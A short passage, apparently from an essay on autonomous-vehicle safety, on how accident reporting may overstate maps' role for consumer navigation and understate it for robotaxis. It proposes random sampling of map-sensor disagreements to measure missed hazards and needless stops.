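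What gets blamed for an accident may also depend on who describes it. Someone who drives into a lake can tell a reporter that the navigation app gave the directions, so maps are easy to blame in stories about consumer navigation. A robotaxi company's recall report describes a defect in the company's product and may not mention the map even if an outdated one contributed. The public record could therefore overstate the role of maps in consumer accidents and understate it for robotaxis.

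Operators could produce better evidence by saving a random sample of the moments when the map and sensors disagreed, including those that ended harmlessly. Staff could then determine which source was right and whether the car acted on it. They would also need a random sample of places where the car detected no conflict. From both samples, an operator could estimate how often its cars miss hazards and how often they slow down or stop unnecessarily.
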